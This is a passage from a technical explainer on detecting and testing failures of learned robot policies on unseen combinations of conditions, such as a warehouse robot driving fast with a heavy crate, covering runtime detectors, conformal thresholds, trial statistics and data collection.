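Some detectors also monitor the robot's planned actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which combines random network distillation on the observations with a measure of uncertainty in the actions. The policy generates a batch of possible action sequences. FIPER then divides the range of each movement into bins and calculates the entropy, which is high if the samples spread over many bins. Variance would be misleading here because a robot that could pass a pillar on either side has a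 high variance in its proposed actions, although both routes are fine. The entropy stays fairly low as long as the samples form a few tight groups.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores, each summed over recent steps, exceed their thresholds. On five tasks, it flagged 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. Its alarms came, on average, after about 30% of the maximum run length. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, the detector flagged every failed run but also 95% of successful ones.

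This detector can miss a policy that is confidently wrong. Suppose the warehouse policy has learned to brake 4 m before the shelf whenever it drives fast. With the heavy crate, it may propose the same action every time, so the entropy stays low and the detector raises no alarm, whatever the novelty score. The detector may also miss a robot arm that smoothly completes the wrong familiar task. ReGuide is better suited to that error because it compares where the arm is heading with where it should go.

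*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with one detector for erratic behaviour and another for lack of progress. The second uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot's actions are solving the task. It could catch a robot that moves smoothly but does the wrong thing, though only after the run has started. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from the robot's actions alone and reports a 9% lead in early detection on unseen tasks.

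Even an early alarm may come too late with the heavy crate. At full speed, the robot needs 8 m to stop, so an alarm 6 m before the shelf cannot prevent the collision. For this order, simply counting the recorded combinations before departure is more useful than a sophisticated monitor during the run.

The tests of these detectors also provide little evidence about unseen combinations. Römer and colleagues changed features such as block sizes and box positions. Xu and colleagues moved a camera, replaced a white or grey towel with a green one, and put an unfamiliar spatula beside another towel. Most of these changes introduce unseen values rather than new combinations of familiar ones. Developers could learn more by removing a combination from the training data of both the policy and the detector, then checking whether the detector flags it.

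### What conformal prediction guarantees

Every detector needs a threshold, and many of these studies set it by conformal prediction. Suppose developers run the robot until they have 19 successful runs, record the highest warning score in each, and set the alarm threshold at the largest of these. If the next successful run comes from the same process, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new run sets off the alarm is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the score is badly designed.

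The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Most of the detectors above use a version in which the threshold changes during a run, but the guarantee has the same form.

The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs under familiar conditions. It doesn't limit missed failures, so even a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about failures would also require failed runs, which they chose not to use because such runs can be dangerous to collect.

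For a new combination, even the limit on false alarms no longer holds. If all 19 runs came from the three familiar combinations, a fast run with the heavy crate is not exchangeable with them. Its score may be higher for harmless reasons, or it may stay low until the collision. *FailureSpot* (2026) has the same mismatch, since it sets its thresholds on successful runs of three tasks and applies them to seven others.

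Xu and colleagues' best scores for detecting failures averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each case. When a real robot started from unfamiliar conditions, thresholds set on familiar runs often led to alarms in most runs, including successful ones. New thresholds based on successes under the new conditions address this problem. For the heavy crate, that would require successful fast runs, and the combination would then no longer be unseen.

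*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate SAFE's detector. On a real arm controlled by the model π0-FAST, this raised the detector's F1 score, which is high only if it catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct, from 0.75 to 0.81. With π0, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that always predicting failure would have scored. The method does not assume that the altered runs are exchangeable with ordinary ones, so it does not restore the guarantee.

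### Evidence that errors are foreseeable

Hansen and Wang make the most optimistic case. They argue that errors in world models are mainly a problem of data coverage, and that signals inside the model can predict them without labels or extra training. Their model turns each image into a compact code, predicts the next code by a form of denoising, and turns it back into an image. They measure three things:

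- how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and back into a code
- how much the prediction still moves in the later denoising steps, much like the filter that Aithal and colleagues used on images
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise

Each of the three scores is divided by the usual amount of change in the scene, because busy scenes raise all of them. On 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between each score and the prediction error was about 0.80 in magnitude.

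They also tested how well the scores identify tasks where the model ignores actions and tasks where its predictions are no better than repeating the last image. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Ignored actions | No better than the last image |
|---|---|---|
| Change after converting to an image and back | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Movement in late denoising steps | 0.868 | 0.939 |
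| Difference between random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training images for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three scores do clearly better than distance to the data, and the amount of data for a task is almost useless as a warning. In the last column, however, the three scores hardly improve on the amount of motion. This is probably because the label depends on motion, since repeating the last image is hard to beat when little moves.

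The held-out sequences all came from the 200 training tasks, so this is evidence about thinly covered parts of familiar tasks. The first score also seems to respond to new tasks. It averaged 3.86 on ten unseen tasks before the model trained on them and about 1.1 afterwards. But these tasks were visually new, and the model could barely reproduce their images.

The three scores might not flag "fast, heavy" as new. A model that has learned the additive rule would predict a robot standing still with a heavy crate after 5 m. That image resembles many in the training data, the denoising may settle quickly, and different random starts may all lead to it. All three scores measure the model's self-consistency, so they can miss a consistent error. Hansen and Wang's results are a good reason to use such scores and support the claim that many errors are foreseeable, but they do not show that a new combination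 with a low score is safe.

### Testing before use

Since no warning signal is reliable enough, developers also need to test the agent on combinations it has not seen, which they can do by removing every recording of a familiar combination, retraining the agent and testing it on that combination. The original warehouse data contain too few combinations for this. Removing the fast runs with the light crate would leave no fast runs, and removing the slow runs with the heavy crate would leave no heavy loads. Removing the slow runs with the light crate would leave two combinations that share neither a speed nor a load.

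When the data include more speeds and loads, developers should hold out combinations that resemble the one they care about. For "fast, heavy", that means the highest recorded speed at which operators carried a fairly heavy load. A missing combination in the middle of the table will usually be easier, because the training data include similar combinations on all sides of it. Developers should also check the training data for near-duplicates of the held-out combination, since a run with a slightly lighter crate could teach the agent almost the same behaviour.

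Good results on held-out combinations can be misleading. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built networks whose last hidden layer is easy to interpret. One network was nearly perfect on new combinations in one task but had not learned reusable parts. It succeeded because of assumptions the researchers had built in for that task, so a similar network might fail on the next set of combinations.

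Changing one factor at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to find. It is also a fairly safe way to start real trials with the heavy crate. If slow is 1 metre per second, developers could keep the heavy crate and raise the speed to 1.2 metres per second. The light crate needs 1.44 m to stop at that speed, so the additive rule predicts 2.44 m for the heavy one and the multiplicative rule predicts 2.88 m. The 44 cm difference is easy to measure, and the robot is still moving slowly. Changing the speed with only the light crate would not show which rule is right, because the rules differ only in how they combine speed and load.

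Each trial needs separate scores for competence and for fidelity, meaning whether the robot did what the order asked. If the robot is told to deliver the heavy crate quickly, and it delivers the crate safely in 18 of 20 trials but always drives slowly, its competence is 90% and its fidelity is zero. A single success rate would hide one of these results. Developers should also record near misses and collisions.

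A small test with no failures does not rule out a high failure rate. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After 300 trials without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 20 trials, the limit is about 14%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

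This limit applies only to the conditions tested and assumes the trials are independent. Three hundred successes with the three familiar combinations provide no limit for the fourth. If the robot starts from the same spot each time and always makes the same movements, 300 trials may provide little more evidence than one. Testing all 15,625 combinations of six attributes 300 times each would take almost 4.7 million trials, so developers have to either assume something about how attributes combine or restrict the orders they accept.

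### Choosing which combinations to record

If policies can combine environmental factors by themselves, developers can skip many combinations when collecting data. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) compares strategies for choosing which combinations to record. In its experiments, in simulation and on a real robot, policies did combine factors to some extent, and strategies that used this ability led to better generalisation than simpler ones for the same effort. On the real robot, however, using earlier robot datasets as well was critical.

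How many combinations developers can skip depends on how the factors interact. With five speeds and five loads, an additive rule needs nine of the 25 combinations, for example every speed with one load and every load with one speed. A table of rank two, like the one for stopping distances, can be completed from two full rows and two full columns, or 16 combinations. If developers don't know how speed and load interact, they should record all 25. Four more attributes with five values each would add only 16 combinations, for a total of 41, if they did not interact with anything. Knowing which pair interacts can therefore save many recordings, but developers who wrongly assume that a pair does not interact will recreate the warehouse problem.

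Warning signals can also guide data collection. Hansen and Wang had their planner search for actions with a high predicted error score and carry them out, collecting 50 runs for each of ten new tasks. After training on these runs and similar ones from ten familiar tasks, the model had a planning score of 0.33 on the new tasks, compared with 0.36 after training on human-played runs. Runs with random actions lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.23, so more data does not always help. On a real robot, this approach has two drawbacks: it seeks out situations that the model cannot predict, and it overlooks those where the model is wrong but its predicted error is low.

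*MEND* (2026) describes a more cautious option: logging a world model's suspicious predictions and using them in later training. The method can also correct a prediction immediately by moving its suspicious parts closer to familiar ones. For the heavy crate, this correction could make the prediction worse, because a prediction can look more familiar without being more accurate.

### What to do with a flagged order

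The robot can refuse the order, but it then misses a delivery that would have gone well if the alarm was false. Refusing is safest before departure, because once the robot is driving fast with a heavy crate, stopping is also an untested manoeuvre.

The robot can also carry out the nearest order that the data cover. But "slow, heavy" and "fast, light" each differ from "fast, heavy" in one attribute, and "fast, light" would bring the customer the wrong crate. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which parts of an order may change. If only the speed may change, a 60 m trip takes about 60 seconds instead of 30. The delay is acceptable here as long as the robot reports it, since someone may have planned around the faster delivery. In other settings, the slower option may not be safer.

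Asking a person works well if they know something that is missing from the recordings, such as the specifications of the brakes. An operator who has never driven fast with a heavy crate may have no better idea than the robot. People's time is also limited. Suppose the robot gets 1,000 orders a day and would fail at 20 of them. At the rates Römer and colleagues measured for FIPER, the robot would raise about 18 correct alarms and 343 false ones. At two minutes each, someone would spend 12 hours a day answering alarms, only one in 20 of which would be real. People may well start approving orders without looking.

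Collecting data is the slowest option, but it is the only one that can extend the training data to cover the order. The developers would need an empty aisle, plenty of room to stop, and trials at gradually rising speeds. The trials might damage the crate or the robot, or show that the order is infeasible. If everything goes well, 300 trials at three minutes each would take 15 hours and put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for that crate on that floor.
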